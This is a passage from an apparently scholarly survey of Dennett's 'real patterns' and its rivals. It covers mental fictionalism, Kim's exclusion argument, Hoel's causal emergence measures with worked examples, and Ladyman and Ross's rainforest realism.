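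Wallace's account has trouble with cases where beliefs explain actions, such as Joe running to the fridge because he believed there was beer in it. She thinks an explanation can appeal to a fiction and still be causal, and she compares Joe's case to explaining Jason's laughter by saying that Superman got his cape stuck in a phone booth. But Jason laughed because he had read the comic or seen the film, and those are real events. No story about Joe made him run, since he would have run even if nobody had ever told one.

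László Kocsis and Krisztián Pete object in the same volume that fictionalists cannot explain how people manage to predict one another if their statements about beliefs are not true. Wallace does say that real activity goes on in the brain when people appear to believe things. The story might track that activity, but this tracking is what needs to be explained. Drayson (2021), in *What we talk about when we talk about mental states*, finds fictionalism undermotivated because most fictionalists do not argue for their starting assumption that there are no mental entities. Wallace is at least open about this, since she offers her view only to people already convinced by the arguments against beliefs.

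### Belief as make-believe

Adam Toon, a philosopher at the University of Exeter, ties the fiction much more closely to what people do. In *Minds, materials and metaphors*, Toon (2020) takes the idea from Kendall Walton's work on games of make-believe. Suppose someone asks where the town of Crotone is and is told it is on the arch of the Italian boot. By pretending that Italy is a boot, the speaker says something true about where Crotone lies. "On the shoelaces" would have been wrong because of the actual coastline.

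Toon applies this to beliefs by changing a well-known story by the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars. In the original, people can talk only about outward behaviour until a genius named Jones (not Dennett's gambler) proposes a theory that people have inner episodes resembling speech. In Toon's version, Jones offers a metaphor instead of a theory. He suggests talking about people as if they always carried an inner notebook, which they trust and consult when they need it.

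Saying that Tom believes the train to Exeter leaves at 12.03 is then a move in this game. The speaker pretends that Tom has the time written down inside him, but really asserts a range of facts about Tom, such as that he hurries to the platform when he sees that it is 12.02, and answers "12.03" if anyone asks. If Tom strolled off to the waiting room instead, the assertion would be false. The relevant facts are too varied to list, so Toon does not try to translate talk about beliefs into talk about behaviour, as some behaviourists had. He thinks the notebook metaphor conveys something that speakers cannot say literally.

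Toon adopts Dennett's phrase and says the metaphor picks out "real patterns" in behaviour. On his view, Tom would have the same beliefs even if nobody were there to describe him. On the question of whether beliefs exist, Toon compares them to angry clouds. No cloud is literally angry, but some clouds are properly called angry within a familiar pretence.

Toon does not treat higher-level things in general as fictions. When Mölder (2023) asked him about tables in *Inner World as a Useful Fiction*, he answered that they are collections of particles and perfectly real. He thinks beliefs are different because taking the inner world literally leads to silly questions. Asking whether a belief is on the left or right side of the skull is like hearing that a man has a chip on his shoulder and asking which shoulder. This is a good argument against people who think of beliefs as objects in the head,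 but it does little against Dennett. If beliefs are patterns in what people do over time, the question is still silly, just as it is silly to ask which cell of the grid contains a glider's speed.

### Is pretending a state of mind?

Critics of fictionalism often say that it defeats itself, a problem philosophers call cognitive collapse. The fictionalist holds that beliefs, desires and other mental states are fictions. But treating something as a fiction seems to require imagining it or pretending that it is so, and these look like mental states. If the fictionalist admits that imagining and pretending exist, it is hard to see why beliefs should not exist too.

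Wallace answers for both eliminativists and fictionalists. Both groups accept that something complicated happens in the brain of someone who would ordinarily be said to be pretending, but they hold that the word "pretending" fails to pick it out. A fictionalist may keep using the word while admitting this.

In *Fictionalism and intentionality*, his chapter in the 2022 volume, Toon thinks the fictionalist's problem is harder than the eliminativist's. An eliminativist claims only that there are no mental states, so a critic who alleges a contradiction has to argue that making any claim requires a belief. A fictionalist adds that talk of mental states is a useful fiction, so the theory itself appears contradictory. Toon's acceptance of real patterns of behaviour does not solve the problem, because his account explains talk of mental states by means of pretence. If pretence were itself a mental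 state, the account could not explain talk about pretence without circularity.

His solution is to treat pretence as a public activity with rules, like putting on a play. He describes an actor at the end of a long tour of J. B. Priestley's *An Inspector Calls*, who may have stopped imagining anything on stage and may be thinking about his weekend. The actor is still pretending to be Inspector Goole, so pretending does not require imagining. It does not require disbelief either, since the actor might agree with every word of the inspector's final speech.

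The solution requires words and plays to have meaning that does not depend on anyone's beliefs. Following Haugeland, Toon sketches how this might happen. People who tend to copy one another, and to punish those who do not conform, will develop customs. Some customs give tools a proper use, as a screwdriver is for turning screws. Some of these tools are sounds and marks, and their meaning is roughly their proper use. Toon says that this is only a sketch and that fictionalism itself supplies no theory of meaning.

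Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa raised a similar objection to Dennett. They asked where an interpreter's own attitudes get their content if other people's attitudes get theirs from being interpreted. But if the pattern exists whether or not anyone interprets it, the interpreter's beliefs are another such pattern, and the regress does not start. Dennett therefore needs the compression test, or something like it, to avoid a problem that Toon solves with social customs.

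Toon's example of the actor shows that pretending does not need a vivid inner experience, but it raises another problem. If pretence is a public practice, there should be public signs of it. A theatre has a stage and a curtain, and a child who says that the doll is asleep will usually admit that it is only a doll. Nothing similar distinguishes "Tom believes the train leaves at 12.03" from ordinary statements. Wallace answers the complaint that talk of belief does not feel like fiction by noting that talk of sunsets doesn't either, although everyone knows that the Earth turns. This is a fair point about feelings, but it helps Toon less because he has made pretence depend on public rules.

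Toon also has to explain why he accepts words on paper as genuine representations but treats inner ones as fictions. He borrows a distinction from the early twentieth-century philosopher Hans Vaihinger between fictions that are merely false, such as the assumption that a sliding object meets no friction, and fictions that are incoherent, such as Vaihinger's example of an atom that has mass but takes up no space. Toon puts inner representations in the incoherent group. Maps and sentences represent things because of social conventions, and no convention governs what is inside a skull. People can still pretend that inner representations exist, as children can play at being invisible without a clear idea of what that would be like. Toon allows that scientists might one day work out a different, technical notion of inner representation. His argument therefore depends on a contested view of what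 representation ordinarily is, and he told Mölder that this reliance was the disadvantage he felt most strongly.

### Amber Ross on games that cannot be wrong

Amber Ross, in *Mental Fictionalism*, first defends Toon's comparison of talk about beliefs with make-believe. Craig Bourne and Emily Caddick Bourne had objected that people learn something about a piece of folded paper by imagining it as an aeroplane, but it is unclear what they learn about behaviour by imagining beliefs behind it. Ross replies that Toon could model talk of belief on fantasy. Children who act out C. S. Lewis's story of Edmund and the enchanted Turkish Delight use an ordinary sweet, and nobody needs to explain its power over him, because in the story it is magic. Ross thinks people treat minds a little like magic, since they are less inclined to say that a system has a mind once they have a full causal explanation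 of what it does.

She then argues that the comparison fails anyway. In a game of make-believe, the rules make things true. If the children agree that a doll with closed eyes is asleep, it is asleep in the game, and no discovery could show that the rule was mistaken. But folk psychology can be mistaken, and people who ask whether elephants can feel sad may learn something about elephants that improves their idea of sadness. Gaps in a fiction are also permanent, whereas research or clearer concepts can fill many gaps in what people say about minds.

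Ross proposes instead that mental states are real patterns at a higher level of abstraction than neurons. Parents look after their children because they love them, because evolution gave them a drive to do so, and because of chemical reactions in their brains. Ross thinks these explanations can all be true, even though they seem to conflict. She suspects people call love a useful fiction mainly because it is hard to keep several levels in mind at once.

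Her first criticism is strong against Wallace, for whom truth about beliefs is truth according to a story. It is weaker against Toon, because people compare Italy to a boot to help describe Italy, and they could replace the boot with a comparison that fits the coastline better. Toon also says that metaphors can be more or less apt. But if people should judge the game by how well it captures regularities in behaviour, they are using Dennett's standard for patterns.

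The point about gaps also causes some trouble for Dennett. He thought Jones and Brown could interpret Ella in conflicting ways with no further fact to show who was right. In that respect her beliefs would resemble Sherlock Holmes's soap, which no amount of research could identify. The resemblance is limited, since Ella's behaviour rules out most interpretations of her, and the rest can still be tested against what she does next.

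### "Am I a Fictionalist?"

Dennett's "Am I a Fictionalist?" is the last chapter of the 2022 volume, and the editors placed it in a part called "Alternatives". He treats fictionalism as a temporary position that better frameworks will replace, then reviews his own theory to correct misunderstandings of it. His answer to the title's question is closer to no than yes.

Dennett was partly responsible for the question, because he had called the self and the centre of gravity theorists' fictions. In *Artifactual selves* (2016), he explained that a theorist's fiction, such as the Equator, is an abstraction and not an illusion. He grouped such fictions with dollars, poems and software, which are not made of any material but depend on material things to carry them. Crane and Farkas (2022), in *Mental fact and mental fiction*, reach a similar view by a different argument. They treat descriptions of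 people's beliefs as simplified models of a very complex reality, and conclude that such models are more unlike fictions than like them.

Toon has pointed to a deeper reason why Dennett could not be a fictionalist. A fictionalist needs a literal use of words to contrast with the pretend one, and Toon finds it in public language, which social norms make meaningful. Talk about beliefs then draws on that meaning. Dennett saw a continuous range of cases from thermostats to Sherlock Holmes, with no principled point at which "as if" becomes real. Toon agrees with him about beliefs but treats public language as an exception. If Dennett was right that there is no such boundary anywhere, talk about beliefs cannot be a metaphor, because there is no literal use to contrast it with.

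### Would a fictionalist do anything differently?

In ordinary cases, a fictionalist and a mild realist make the same predictions. Both expect Tom to hurry to the platform. They use the same method, and Toon and Dennett agree that it works because of a pattern in what Tom does. They differ a little in more unusual cases.

| Case | Meg Wallace | Toon | Dennett |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A thermostat turns on the boiler | It has no beliefs, even in the story | The metaphor fits, but only slightly | It has a few very simple beliefs |
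| Scientists find sentence-like structures in the brain that guide action | Her main reason for fictionalism is gone | It is debatable whether these are beliefs | Beliefs were real already, and now there is an explanation of them |
| People stop finding talk of belief useful | There is no reason to keep the fiction | The behaviour that the metaphor described may still be there | The pattern may still be there |

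The three differ here in what they would say, not in what they expect to happen. The brain case comes nearest to a test, since such a discovery would damage Wallace's position and leave Dennett's intact. But it would not settle the matter in Dennett's favour, because he himself expected some loose version of the language of thought to prove correct, and he could still say that the pattern was real if scientists found nothing of the kind.

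To find out whether elephants feel sad, Wallace's fictionalist, taken strictly, should consult the story, while a mild realist should study elephants. Wallace could let new evidence change the story, but then the story would differ little from a theory that scientists try to improve. Toon would also study elephants, because his game depends on how they behave.

The remaining disagreement between Toon and Dennett is mostly about the word "belief". Toon thinks ordinary talk of belief involves the idea of something written inside people, and that the talk is true only as metaphor because nothing is written there. Dennett thinks the talk is true of the pattern. Usage partly supports each of them. People ask whether Tom really believes something or is only acting as if he does, and they expect an answer, which they would not if they asked whether Italy is really a boot. But most people would probably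 stop attributing beliefs to Stich's organic puppets if they learned that Martians controlled them, even though the puppets' behaviour would be as regular as before. This suggests that what happens inside matters to the ordinary concept.

When an old description proves wrong, scientists sometimes keep the word and sometimes conclude that the thing doesn't exist. Physicists kept the word "atom", which means "uncuttable", but gave up part of the old idea when they split the atom. Chemists stopped believing in phlogiston, the substance that burning was supposed to release, when they found that nothing fitted its description. Toon and Dennett agree that behaviour contains the patterns, but disagree about whether those patterns are enough like what people have always meant by beliefs to be called beliefs.

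## 1997 to 2025: Whether emergent patterns cause anything

People usually think that their beliefs make them act. Tom hurries to the platform because he believes the train leaves at 12.03. If his belief is a pattern, it is hard to see how it could move his legs, and Davidson had already objected that patterns are abstract and cause nothing. Jaegwon Kim, a philosopher at Brown University, sharpened this problem with an argument that threatens the causal power of any higher-level property that depends on something physical without being identical to it.

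### Kim's exclusion argument

Kim defended several versions of the argument from the late 1980s onwards. Raatikainen (2018), in *Kim on Causation and Mental Causation*, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy list its premises slightly differently. Applied to Tom, it goes like this:

1. Tom's belief depends on the state of his brain, so that whenever that state occurs, the belief does too.
2. The belief is not the same thing as the brain state, because people whose brains are in different states can share it.
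3. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. The movement of Tom's legs therefore has one, presumably his brain state.
4. An event with one sufficient cause has no second, separate cause, except in cases like a firing squad, where any one of several bullets would have killed the victim.
5. People's actions are not constantly coincidences of that kind.
6. So the brain state moves Tom's legs, and his belief has no work left to do.

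Kim used the argument to attack the second step. He thought that if beliefs and pains cause things, they must be physical. In *Emergence: Core ideas and issues*, Kim (2006) described how someone might show that pain is physical by defining it as the state that typically results from injury and leads to avoidance, then finding the brain state that fits the definition.

Kim (1999), in *Making Sense of Emergence*, argued that the only way to cause a higher-level property is to cause whatever it depends on. A bee sting causes pain by making certain nerve cells fire. One belief could likewise cause another only by changing the brain, so the argument against beliefs causing physical changes also applies to beliefs causing other beliefs.

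The same steps apply outside the mind. In the Game of Life, the third step is certain, because the rule for cells determines what every cell does next. When an eater destroys a glider, the cells suffice for the result, so the eater seems to do nothing. Block's *Do Causal Powers Drain Away?* (2003) asked whether the argument makes all causation above basic physics an illusion. If it does, neurons cause no more than beliefs do. Kim resisted that conclusion, pointing out that a one-kilogram vase falling from a window scatters air molecules because of its mass, although no part of the vase has that mass.

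One reply is that a glider on any particular occasion is an arrangement of cells, so there is only one cause and nothing to exclude. This works well for gliders but is harder to apply to beliefs as Dennett described them, because he found the pattern in what a person does over a long time, and no single brain state is an obvious candidate for that pattern.

### The "Free Lunch" sign

Some readers of a draft of "Real Patterns" thought Dennett had in effect accepted the sixth step. He answered in a footnote that their notion of causation was too simple. He argued that anyone who finds a predictive pattern of the kind he described has thereby found a causal power, meaning a difference in the world that makes a later difference. Experimenters can test for this by varying one thing and watching another.

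In Dennett's example, a restaurant puts a sign reading "Free Lunch" in its window. The sign more reliably makes people believe that lunch is free in New York than in Tokyo, and so draws a different crowd. Dennett expected changes in the sign's meaning to predict the size of the crowd better than changes in its colour or typeface. He reported no experiment, but a restaurant owner could easily run one. Red letters, blue letters and the words "Lunch Is on Us" should all attract about as many people, but adding the word "Tomorrow" should empty the restaurant. Dennett thought this regularity was causal even though nobody can derive it from a strict law. He also thought philosophers had taken their idea of causation from too few examples in physics and chemistry.

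This answer depends on a theory of causation in which changing a cause changes its effect. The philosopher James Woodward later developed such a theory in detail, called interventionism. Roughly, it holds that C causes E if and only if an intervention on C would change E.

On this theory, Kim's argument looks much weaker, because it treats causes as sufficient conditions. Raatikainen imagines a woman who puts cyanide in her husband's drink and also casts a spell on it. The cursed cyanide is sufficient for death, but the curse makes no difference. Similarly, the exact arrangement of ink in the sign may be sufficient for the crowd, given everything else about the street, but most small changes to the ink would not affect the crowd. An effect can also have several causes without any coincidence. A short circuit, oxygen and something to burn can together cause a house fire, and none of them excludes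 the others. So the meaning and the ink can both be causes. The ink matters too, because painting over the letters would also keep the customers away.

Kim would probably reply that this is the wrong kind of causation. In 2007 he wrote that human agency requires mental states to produce their effects through a continuous process in which something like energy or momentum passes from cause to effect. Light travels from the sign to people's eyes, nerves fire and legs move, but the meaning transfers no energy. Kim could add that the experiment never varies the meaning alone. Rewording the sign changes the ink, and moving it to Tokyo changes the brains of the people who read it.

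The trouble with this reply is that transfers of energy and matter are not enough to identify the relevant causes. Raatikainen gives the example of a billiard cue that passes both momentum and a dot of blue chalk to the ball. Only the momentum affects the ball's path. The natural explanation is that the ball would have gone the same way without the chalk, which is a claim about what makes a difference. Dennett's answer therefore seems good enough for the kind of causation that most experiments test, though it will not satisfy someone who is sure that causes must exert a physical force. His answer also meets Davidson's worry, because on this theory the cause is the fact that the sign means one thing and not another, and such a fact can make a difference even if meanings are abstract.

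### Cheap predictions and long derivations

Bedau's account of weak emergence, published six years after Dennett's footnote, is based on almost the opposite feature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes weak emergence as a kind of incompressibility in explanation, meaning that no law about the whole lets us avoid simulating the parts step by step.

Dennett's patterns are real because there is a shortcut, whereas Bedau's emergence requires that there be none, so the best examples for one tend to be poor examples for the other. A lone glider is a strong real pattern but a poor case of underivability, because simple arithmetic gives its later position. The R pentomino also starts as five cells, and listing them takes no more bits than listing a glider's. But it throws out debris for 1,103 ticks before it settles into shapes that stay put or blink and six gliders that fly away forever,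 and people learned this by running it. It is a good example for Bedau up to tick 1,103 and for Dennett afterwards, when every remaining shape has a shortcut. Taken literally, though, Dennett's definition counts bits and not steps, so the whole run qualifies as a real pattern, because the five cells and the rule reproduce all of it.

Weak emergence does not by itself answer Kim, because a long derivation still goes through the cells at every tick. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, weak emergentists typically deny that higher-level properties bring fundamentally new powers, and claim instead that they are effective in a distinctive way. If a thirsty woman's neurons had been in a slightly different state, she would still have been thirsty and still have reached for the glass. This is the difference-making idea again, and it suits Dennett's patterns better than Bedau's. Thirst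 has fairly regular effects that an experimenter can test, whereas a process that nobody can predict without running it offers much less to test.

### Effective information

In 2013, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel, with Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi, proposed measuring causation at each level and comparing the results. They used the term causal emergence for cases where a higher-level description scores higher than the lower-level one it summarises. *When the map is better than the territory* (Hoel 2016) gives a small example with four states, here called A, B, C and D. From A, B or C, the system moves at random to one of those three, each with a probability of one third. From D, it always stays in D.

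The measure is called effective information. An experimenter sets the system to each state equally often and calculates how many bits of information the chosen state gives about the next one.

- Over all the experiments, the four next states are equally likely, so before knowing the choice the experimenter is uncertain by 2 bits.
- After choosing A, B or C, the experimenter still faces three equally likely outcomes, or log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. After choosing D, nothing is uncertain. The average is ¾ × 1.58 ≈ 1.19 bits.
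- Effective information is the difference, 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits.

A, B and C can also be treated as a single state, "roaming". A roaming system keeps roaming, and a system in D stays there. With two states, each set half the time, the experimenter starts with 1 bit of uncertainty and ends with none. Effective information is 1 bit, so the cruder description scores 0.19 bits higher.

Hoel compares causation at higher levels to an error-correcting code for messages sent over a noisy line. Someone who uses all four states as signals tries to send 2 bits per step, but the receiver will often mistake A for B. If the sender uses only "roaming" and D, each step carries 1 bit without errors, so a twelve-bit message takes twelve steps instead of six but arrives intact.

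Grouping can raise the score even without randomness. Hoel describes a deterministic network of six logic gates that scores 2.43 bits gate by gate but 3 bits after grouping, because different states of the gates often lead to the same next state. Different states can also lead to the same next state in the Game of Life, where a grid with one ON cell and an empty grid are both empty at the next tick.

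If effective information measures causal power, Hoel has turned Kim's argument around, and it is the lower level that falls short. But the extra 0.19 bits in the example have a simple source. An experimenter who sets "roaming" and D equally often puts the system in D half the time, compared with a quarter of the time before. The calculation can separate this change from the change of description:

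| Description | How often the experimenter sets each state | Effective information | Share of the maximum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four states | A, B, C and D a quarter each | 0.81 bits | 0.41 |
| Two states | Roaming three quarters, D a quarter | 0.81 bits | 0.81 |
| Two states | Roaming a half, D a half | 1 bit | 1 |
| Four states | A, B and C a sixth each, D a half | 1 bit | 0.50 |

Both descriptions give the same number of bits when the experiments are the same. The gain comes entirely from choosing D more often, which an experimenter who thinks in terms of four states can also do.

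Hoel acknowledges that choosing a model "warps" the distribution of interventions, and he thinks this is how a higher-level model uses more of a system's capacity. He answers the objection that the experimenter imposes the distribution by saying that nature may also put systems into some states more often than others. If so, the amount of causal emergence depends partly on the system's surroundings, whose influence the uniform distribution was meant to exclude.

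### Dewhurst's two questions

In *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, the philosopher Joe Dewhurst (2020) argues that Hoel's emergence is causal and emergent only in a weak sense. Effective information measures how reliably an arbitrary intervention has a predictable result, so it fits with Woodward's theory. It can show that a higher-level description gives better causal explanations, but that is not enough to show that minds have powers beyond those of brains.

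Dewhurst also points out that nobody can intervene on the higher level alone. In the four-state example, the only way to make the system roam is to put it in A, B or C. If grouping the states had increased the causal power, there should be a matching increase among the four ungrouped states, because the intervention is the same. He therefore thinks the emergence is epistemic, meaning that it concerns what people can explain and predict. He writes that "nothing has changed other than our way of describing the system", and the table above supports him.

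Dewhurst uses real patterns to explain why the result still matters. He relies on the philosopher Don Ross's version of Dennett's definition, which requires a pattern to support predictions and to encode the facts more efficiently than the bit map. The grouping in Hoel's example qualifies. A bit map of the system's history takes 2 bits per step, but if the system starts in A, someone who knows that it will never reach D needs only about 1.58. That reduction doesn't depend on anyone's interests, so the higher-level pattern can be objectively there, and useful for choosing interventions, without having any new causal power. Dewhurst suggests that Hoel's measure offers a formal way to decide which description captures such patterns best. He also allows that if causation consists only of informational relations of this kind, weak emergence may be the only emergence worth wanting.

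The two ideas match less closely than Dewhurst makes it sound. A system that cycles forever through states A, B, C and D has a history about as compressible as a history can be, so it contains a strong real pattern. But its effective information is already 2 bits, the maximum for four states, and grouping the states can only lower it. Grouping also can only lower the effective information of a single glider on a grid whose edges join up, if one considers only the states such a glider can be in. Effective information helps to choose between levels, but a pattern can be real at a level that does not have the most effective information.

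### The measures since 2023

Hoel (2025) replaced the original measure in *Causal Emergence 2.0*. He accepted that critics had a point about its reliance on uniform interventions, and he was unhappy that it picked out only the single best level. The new score is determinism plus specificity minus 1, so it is at most 1. Determinism is high if each state leads reliably to a particular next state, and specificity is high if different states lead to different next states. With uniform interventions, the score equals the old measure divided by its maximum, as in the last column of the table. Grouping raises the score for the four-state example from 0.41 to 1.

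This change lets Hoel detect emergence that his old measure missed. Suppose that eight states form two blocks of four, and that each state leads at random to a member of its own block. The old measure gives 1 bit both before and after the states are grouped into blocks, so it shows no emergence. The new score rises from one third to 1.

Hoel then follows a path from the most detailed description to the crudest useful one, grouping a few more states at each step, and credits each level with the gain it adds. In one system of eight states, the bottom level contributes 0.66 and the levels above it 0.33. Because no level excludes another, Hoel sees this as a milder answer to Kim than his earlier claim that the higher level takes precedence over the lower one. He also measures how evenly the gains are spread across levels, and calls a system more complex if many levels contribute.

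Hoel reports that gains appear even without uniform interventions, for example when one uses the frequencies with which a system actually visits its states. In the first two rows of the table, the experiments are the same, yet the score doubles from 0.41 to 0.81. The number of bits does not change, but the maximum falls from 2 bits to 1 because there are two states instead of four. In the version of the theory based on determinism and specificity, grouping states can never increase the information if the interventions stay the same, so any gain must come from having fewer states to describe. Hoel wants to show that higher levels add more than "mere compression", but under these conditions his score seems to measure something very close to it.

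Hoel acknowledges that the results depend on the path taken and that searching all the groupings quickly becomes impossible. There are 4,140 ways to group eight states and more than 50 trillion ways to group twenty.

*Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a rival definition of emergence, by Fernando Rosas and colleagues, that does not require choosing a grouping in advance. It is based on information about the future that the parts carry only jointly. Hoel objects that such measures depend on how much the observed data happen to vary, which is a fact about the data and not about causes.

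*A Law of Emergence* (2025) keeps Hoel's interventions but warns that the results of a badly chosen one may reflect the intervention more than the system. It proposes fixing the higher-level state and leaving everything else as random as possible. This removes arbitrary choices about the details, but the experimenter must still decide how often to set each higher-level state, and that choice produced the gain in the four-state example.

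*Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (2026) allows researchers to group the causes and leave the effects in full detail. This test is fairer because a crude description can no longer score well merely by predicting crude outcomes. The four-state example passes, since choosing "roaming" half the time and D the other half still gives 1 bit of information about which of the four states comes next.

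*Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) treats Hoel's theory as a special case of a wider framework and sets two conditions for a usable grouping. The first, much like Carroll and Parola's, is that the higher-level description should have workable dynamics of its own. The second is that replacing detailed states with the higher-level state that summarises them should introduce little error. Both are conditions for a good description, and a description could meet them without adding any causal power.

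All of Hoel's gains vanish if every state at the bottom level leads to exactly one next state and no two states lead to the same one. Many physicists think the basic laws are like this. Hoel replies that only a model of the entire universe could be like this, and that nobody could intervene on such a model from outside, so it would contain no causation for higher levels to lose. His reply fits the theory that Dennett's footnote needs. Kim would disagree, because energy would still pass from place to place in such a universe, and he thinks causation consists in that transfer.

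## 2000 to 2026: Real patterns as an account of every science

Dennett's test applies to more than beliefs. Any data with a description shorter than the bit map contain a real pattern, whether they come from a person's behaviour, a chemical reaction or a stock market. The philosopher Don Ross used this idea to build a general account of what exists. He set it out in *Rainforest Realism: A Dennettian Theory of Existence*, his chapter in *Dennett's Philosophy* (2000), a collection he co-edited.

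The rainforest view is a reply to Quine's sparse, desert-like picture of what exists. Quine, who had taught Dennett, thought we should find out what exists by writing the best overall scientific theory in formal logic and seeing what must exist for it to be true. He expected to need only physical objects and sets. In *Patterns All The Way Up*, Ladyman sees two problems with this. Physicists agree that their most fundamental well-tested theories are incomplete, so a strict follower of Quine would have to leave the list of what exists blank for now. Combining the sciences would not fill it either, because one good theory treats an iron bar as continuous matter and another treats it as a lattice of separate atoms, and no single list can include both descriptions as they stand.

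James Ladyman, a philosopher at the University of Bristol, joined Ross in looking for a different rule. Quine's slogan was that to be is to be the value of a bound variable, or roughly, to be something that must exist if the theory is true. In *Every Thing Must Go* (2007), Ladyman and Ross replaced this with a rule that Ladyman later stated on Mindscape's *Episode 33* as "to be is to be a real pattern". They combined it with structural realism, the view that successful theories describe the world's structure correctly even when they are wrong about the things that have that structure. Suñé and Martínez report that Ladyman and Ross were instrumentalists about "self-subsistent individual objects, chairs and electrons alike", but realists about what the sciences describe. On this view, chairs, electrons and beliefs all exist in the same way, if they exist at all.

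### Three conditions

A slogan this broad needs a strict definition of a real pattern. McAllister names two results of Dennett's account that Ladyman and Ross wanted to avoid. It let in far too many patterns, and it seemed to make their reality depend on how much noise an observer would put up with. In their definition, a pattern is real if and only if it meets three conditions, which in simpler words are:

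1. The pattern is projectable.
2. Some model of it carries information about a set of data, in an encoding with less logical depth than the bit map of those data.
3. No physically possible device could work out the same data from another real pattern of lower logical depth.

Projectability is about prediction. One thing projects another if a computer could calculate the second from the first, as astronomers calculate where a planet will be from where the planets are now. Ladyman and Ross require a projectable pattern to work for many inputs that nobody has observed, because a machine could handle a single case by storing the line "given this input, print that output". This condition fixes a weakness in Dennett's wording, which covers only the data at hand. A regularity that ran through 900 dots by luck and stopped at the edge of the frame would pass his test. Dennett's gamblers show that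 he cared about prediction, but he left it out of his criterion for a real pattern.

The condition on encoding keeps Dennett's idea of economy but measures it differently. The physicist Charles Bennett introduced logical depth in a 1988 paper, and *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) reproduces its abstract. Bennett observed that a random sequence, a row of zeros and a gas all seem trivial, whereas a human body and the digits of π contain evidence of a complicated history. He measured the difference by the time a standard computer needs to produce the object from a description with no redundancy. *Randomness, Information, and Complexity* (2012) defines depth more simply as the time needed to run the shortest program for the object, and suggests life as the best example of depth.

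Depth reflects the number of computing steps, which Dennett's test left out, so it can vary independently of program length. A million coin tosses have no short program and a million zeros have a very short one, but both are shallow because the computer does little more than print them. The debris of the R pentomino is deep for its size because its program is tiny but, as far as anyone knows, the computer has to calculate every tick.

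The new condition would be very weak by itself. A copy of the first half of the million coin tosses would meet it, because the copy carries information about the whole list and takes half as many steps to print. The copy fails to count as a real pattern only because it predicts no further toss, so projectability excludes much of the junk.

The requirement that a real pattern have no simpler rival that predicts as much is meant to stop the number of real patterns from exploding. Suñé and Martínez call the underlying idea a non-redundancy principle: the list of what exists should contain exactly the patterns needed to reconstruct the data completely. On the most natural reading, both Jones's simple bars and Brown's more complicated pattern meet the requirement, because nothing simpler than the bars predicts what they predict, and Brown's pattern predicts more successfully than the bars. A third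 gambler's pattern, as complicated as Brown's but no more successful than Jones's, fails it regardless of anyone's tolerance for noise. McAllister reads the requirement more strictly, as leaving only one real pattern in any set of data.

Because the definition refers to a "physically possible device" rather than a person, a pattern can be real even if no person could ever detect it, as long as physics allows something to do so. Ladyman explains that anyone who uses a theory is part of the universe and cannot include a complete description of themselves in it, so the definition refers to perspectives inside the world, not to a view of everything at once.

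### The glider put through the definition

Suppose a hundred gliders move across a grid of 1,000 × 1,000 cells for 400 ticks, far enough apart not to collide. The data are the state of every cell at every tick.

Gliders are projectable because one law gives their positions at later ticks from nearly every starting point on the grid. Their encoding is also efficient. A computer needs a few thousand steps to write out the 2,400 bits that describe a hundred gliders, but 400 million to print the bit map.

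One rival description, a list of the 500 cells that are ON at the start, also fixes the whole record, but it takes 10,000 bits, so it is no shorter. Another leaves out the gliders' phases, which saves 200 bits, but then nobody could work out exactly which cells are ON at a given tick. Gliders therefore pass the test. If someone claimed that every glider carries an invisible passenger, this longer description would predict the same cells as the plain one, so it would be redundant. The test is meant to exclude such additions, but Suñé and Martínez found that its wording still lets through some good patterns with useless noise attached.

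Read literally, the definition compares the logical depth of descriptions but leaves out the work of predicting from them, which is where thinking in terms of gliders saves the most. It therefore only partly corrects Dennett's neglect of computing steps. Suñé and Martínez consider logical depth an idiosyncratic choice. Their own version returns to the length of the shortest program and gives the same results in their examples.

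Ladyman and Ross's definition does better with Nozick's Martians, who predict a stockbroker's order from the particles in his body. A list of those particles is enormously longer than a list of his beliefs and desires, so it isn't a more compact alternative, and the beliefs still count as real. Dennett had said that the Martians would be missing something real, and the definition gives a reason that doesn't depend on how clever the observer is.

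### Where the Game of Life misleads

Ladyman thinks the Game of Life is a good introduction to real patterns but in several ways a bad model of the world. The grid has a bottom level, but nobody knows whether nature has one. Its cells do not push or pull on one another, because the mechanism that changes them is hidden in the computer. Gliders also appear in only one kind of data, the record of the cells.

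Scientists usually want more than that before they accept that something exists. Geologists proposed tectonic plates to explain rocks and fossils, but the idea was generally accepted only after magnetic measurements of the ocean floor supported it. Some physicists refused to accept atoms until Jean Perrin showed that entirely different methods gave matching values for the number of atoms in a sample. Ladyman calls this triangulation. Although it is not one of the three conditions of 2007, it seems to protect against flukes better than any count of bits or steps, since an accidental regularity in one kind of data is unlikely to appear in another.

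Descriptions in real sciences also lose information. A description of a glider in the Game of Life gives back every cell exactly, whereas the gas laws use three quantities to describe about 10²³ particles and recover their behaviour only approximately.

What exists can also depend on scale. Some of the gas that astronomers study has fewer atoms per cubic centimetre than the best vacuum made on Earth. It behaves like a gas over light years, but not over a few centimetres. Ladyman and Ross apply this idea to everything. In Interalia Magazine's *Metaphysics Naturalized*, Ladyman says that there is as yet no account of a fundamental level and no reason to think one exists, so philosophers should unify the sciences without it. Dennett's patterns were always patterns in something else, such as dots or behaviour, but Ladyman and Ross take that something else to be a pattern as well.

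### What is in the box?

David Wallace, a philosopher of physics at the University of Pittsburgh, also started from Dennett's paper but kept the idea that a pattern exists in something at a lower level. In 2003 he proposed a principle he named Dennett's criterion, which he repeated word for word in 2010 and in his 2012 book *The Emergent Multiverse*, according to Mulder's *The Classical Stance* (2024). Under this criterion, a large-scale object is a pattern, and whether the pattern is real depends on how useful the theories that include it are, especially how much they explain and how reliably they predict. The criterion does not involve bits or computing steps. Mulder gives the example of an object consisting of the water in the Bosphorus and the atoms in someone's right toe, which fails the criterion because no theory gains anything by including it.

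Wallace defends this approach with the example of a sealed box whose contents physicists can describe either as 10²⁴ molecules or as a continuous fluid. He rejects three other ways of relating the two descriptions.

The first is disunity, which Fodor made popular in 1974. Its defenders treat the two theories as independent, each with its own domain, and see no reason to think that molecules are a better guide to what exists than fluids are. This view is most plausible where nobody has connected two sciences in detail. But physicists have derived the Navier-Stokes equation from the motion of molecules and, especially for dilute gases, have calculated viscosities and heat capacities that match measurements. Wallace thinks such a tight connection between two theories would be inexplicable if the things they describe had nothing to do with each other.

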